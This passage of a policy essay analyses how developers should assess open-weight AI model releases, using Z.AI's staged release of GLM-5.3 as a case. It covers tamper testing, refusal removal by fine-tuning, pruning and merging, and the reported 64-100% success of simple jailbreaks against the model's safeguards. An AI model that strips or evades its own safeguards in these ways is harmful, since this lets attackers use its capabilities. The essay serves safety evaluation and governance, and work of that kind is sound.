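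The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb.

Before release, the developer carries out two kinds of analysis. The worst-case analysis simulates the ways people might alter the weights, including fine-tuning, direct editing and merging them with another model. The marginal analysis compares the release with existing tools and models. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

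| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered for misuse | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with particular safeguards | Restrict or stage access |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for unacceptable outcomes | Suspend or postpone the release |

The red lines are in a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Nobody can recall published weights, so if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures outside the model can help.

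Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. A host's safeguards reduce the risk from a capable model. Published weights reach all four groups of actors at once, in settings the developer can't oversee, so the same ability is more likely to cause harm.

This argument is sound, but a developer applying it has to specify whether the lower threshold applies to the model's score as released or its score after tampering. Suppose the limit for a hosted model is 40% of dangerous tasks, and the developer lowers it to 30% for open weights. A model that completes 25% as released and 45% after tampering would pass on the first score and fail on the second. Tse and colleagues say the assessment should use the score after tampering. But part of their reason for the lower threshold is that people can remove the safeguards, and a test of the altered model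 already accounts for that, so applying the full reduction as well would count the same danger twice. Some reduction is still justified, because more people can attempt an attack and nobody is monitoring them.

### Deciding without numbers

The framework gives no numerical limits for its zones, but it still settles some cases. A developer cannot put a model in the green zone just by showing that it refuses harmful requests, because altered versions of the model have to be acceptable too.

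In harder cases, evaluators have to make judgements that the categories don't settle. Deployment environment and threat source differ little between large open-weight releases, because anyone may download them and use them anywhere, so the decision depends mostly on capability and resilience. Resilience has no agreed unit, so one evaluator could cite improving computer security and choose yellow, while another could cite unpatched hospital computers and choose red. The zone definitions don't resolve this disagreement, because an evaluator has to know what is "acceptable" or "tolerable" before choosing a zone.

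Tse and colleagues also scale the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of those get the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits. Models level with them get standardised tests, and models well behind get lighter checks. But a model can fall into different categories on different tests, as Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 does. On CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws, it scored 84.5%, just above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%. The cautious course would be to use the strictest category that any relevant test puts the model in.

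### The staged release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 provides a strong argument for retesting a model after changes in post-training. According to Z.AI's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training. Z.AI had added tasks in finding software flaws and expected progress there, but was surprised by how quickly the ability kept growing as the model began to plan complete attacks. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. CAISI had completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 only about five weeks before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3.

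On August 14, 2026, Z.AI said that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Tse and colleagues describe the later stages as wider access and a paid service, followed by release of the full weights once the safety evaluations and preparations were complete. For this they cite Z.AI's August 14 statement, which could only have announced the plan. Z.AI staff helped write the framework and may have known the outcome, but readers cannot learn the evaluation results from the citation.

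The model card on Hugging Face, also called *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on 16 benchmarks and detailed settings for most of them, but it includes no refusal rates and no results for a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.AI limited sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. Z.AI could not enforce that limit on people who later downloaded the weights, and Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would be unable to control how they modified or used the model.

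Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3. The comparison also does not show how Claude's weights would behave without their filters, but it is still relevant to real attacks because attackers can get Claude only with its safeguards on. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 would have stopped some casual misuse, though a skilled group could probably have trained them away.

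The model card allows a rough estimate of what the release added. Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, through the same scaffold on the 869 tasks of ExploitGym, which also tests exploitation. Within two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 36, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. But Z.AI adjusted the time limits for each model's usual speed. GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 produces 40, so Kimi K3 needs about six hours to produce as much text as GLM-5.3 does in two. In six hours, Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks, reducing the difference to 4.0 points. The larger difference applies to attackers who are short of time, and the smaller one to those who can wait. Z.AI ran each test once, without web access, so a better-equipped attacker might get more from either model.

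The comparison with closed models is less clear. Z.AI's documentation attributes the 78.0% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5, but its model card lists the same score under Fable 5 with "fallback", the public product that passes flagged requests to a weaker model. The score is probably Mythos's, since Fable performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests. If so, it belongs to a model that most attackers cannot obtain, and comparing the release with that model makes the release look less significant than it was.

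*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar comparison to suggest that alarm about open weights may exceed the threat. It cites a US and UK government evaluation in which Kimi K3 ran arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on none of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was less capable than those models, but it doesn't show how much Kimi K3 added to what attackers already had. GLM-5.3 also scored much higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

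### Options between open and closed

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with a model's openness depending on its demonstrated safety and the circumstances of use. A developer can apply this idea to each component separately. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a component available from giving people the practical means to use it. For example, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights are public, but most people have no computer that could run them. Compressed versions published by others make the model easier to run, and Hugging Face already lists 37.

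Which components a developer should share depends on the benefit it hopes to provide. Someone adapting a model to a neglected language needs to fine-tune it, which the developer can offer as a hosted service. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need access to its weights and internal activity, but they could examine these on the developer's machines. A hospital that must keep its records on site needs its own copy of the model, which requires the developer to give up control of the weights.

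Earlier experiments found that hosted fine-tuning can remove refusals too, but the developer can see the training data and close an account. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning an open release could first offer unrestricted hosted fine-tuning for a while and watch what people try to do. Users would have little reason to disguise harmful training data, so the developer would get a more realistic preview of misuse.

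More ambitious schemes divide the weights. In split deployment, some of a model's layers run on the user's computer and the rest stay on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that nobody knows how the difficulty changes with the model's size or the share of layers kept on the server. Constant communication between the two machines also slows the model down. Another approach trains selected abilities into separate modules that the developer can withhold, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

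Vetted downloads give approved organisations a complete copy of the weights. They suit the hospital, but each copy adds a risk of a leak. If each holder independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 holders and 63% with 200. A developer should therefore offer downloads to many organisations only if it could tolerate a public release.

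OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models, and DeepLearning.AI contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.AI's temporary one. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests.

A delay leaves the eventual risk the same unless something changes in the meantime. The developer might strengthen the weights, learn something that stops the release, or give defenders time to repair their software. Z.AI's models had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects by August, and Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's partners with finding more than 10,000 in critical software. But attackers can still use a flaw until the people affected install a repair, and two weeks is a short time for that. A developer would do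 better to tie the end of a delay to test results and installed repairs than to a date.

Even so, Z.AI's delay set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by eWeek, believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety reasons for postponing the release of open weights. Wagner works for Concordia AI, Z.AI's partner on the framework.

### Steps that lack reliable methods

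Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open weights, and several directly affect this procedure. Testing altered weights is the most important step and the least settled. There is no standard set of attacks, and results depend on the training data, the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and the number of steps. A safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Fine-tuning has received most of the attention, but pruning (deleting some weights), compression and merging can also weaken a model's safety. Trying every combination would be too expensive, and researchers don't yet know which attacks they could safely leave out. A developer should therefore publish the attacks it tried and their cost, and treat the strongest result as a lower bound on the danger.

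Tests with added documents are also immature. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models use retrieved information less well when they lack knowledge of the field. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so filtering a field out of the training data might give some protection even when the model can search the web. Developers should not count on that protection until someone tests it on realistic tasks.

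After a release, copies of the model are hard to track. Watermarks hidden in a model can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression. Tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and many models combine several ancestors. A developer may therefore never learn that an altered version has made its assessment out of date.

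Encryption might let a developer publish weights that nobody can run without the developer's help, but existing methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

Developers often omit even the tests that are possible. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded open-weight language model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Only gpt-oss came with results from tampering tests. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safety technique they looked for, although a developer may use a technique without reporting it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one followed all four of the evaluation practices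 the paper proposes, and most followed none. Outsiders can do some of this testing once the weights are public, but some major developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety testers from legal action.

### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems, a division similar to the one between weights and surrounding components. Duties for systems depend largely on their use. For example, a company that sells software for choosing job applicants has to manage the software's risks and allow for human oversight, whichever model it contains. Duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer and apply before anyone has chosen a particular use.

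The strictest model duties apply to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Tse and colleagues note that openly licensed models are not exempt. Their developers must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers cannot easily report incidents involving copies they cannot see, and securing the weights against theft matters mainly before publication.

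The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Developers who sign it agree to draw out a model's abilities with methods such as fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools. Their tests should at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model. They also agree to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. This supports testing open-weight models with refusals removed and with good public scaffolds.

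The law is weaker once other people change the model. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change uses enough computing power, but removing refusals uses far too little. A company could therefore offer an altered model that is far more likely to help attackers without becoming responsible for evaluating it as a new model. This makes the original developer's tests before release especially important.

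How much testing regulators can demand is also unsettled. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluations should not be excessively burdensome, and that regulators need ways to identify cheaper tests that are "equally effective". A developer might cite this to argue that testing the weights as released is enough. The gpt-oss study would be strong evidence against this, because the released model's refusals hid what it could do on the long-form biology questions.
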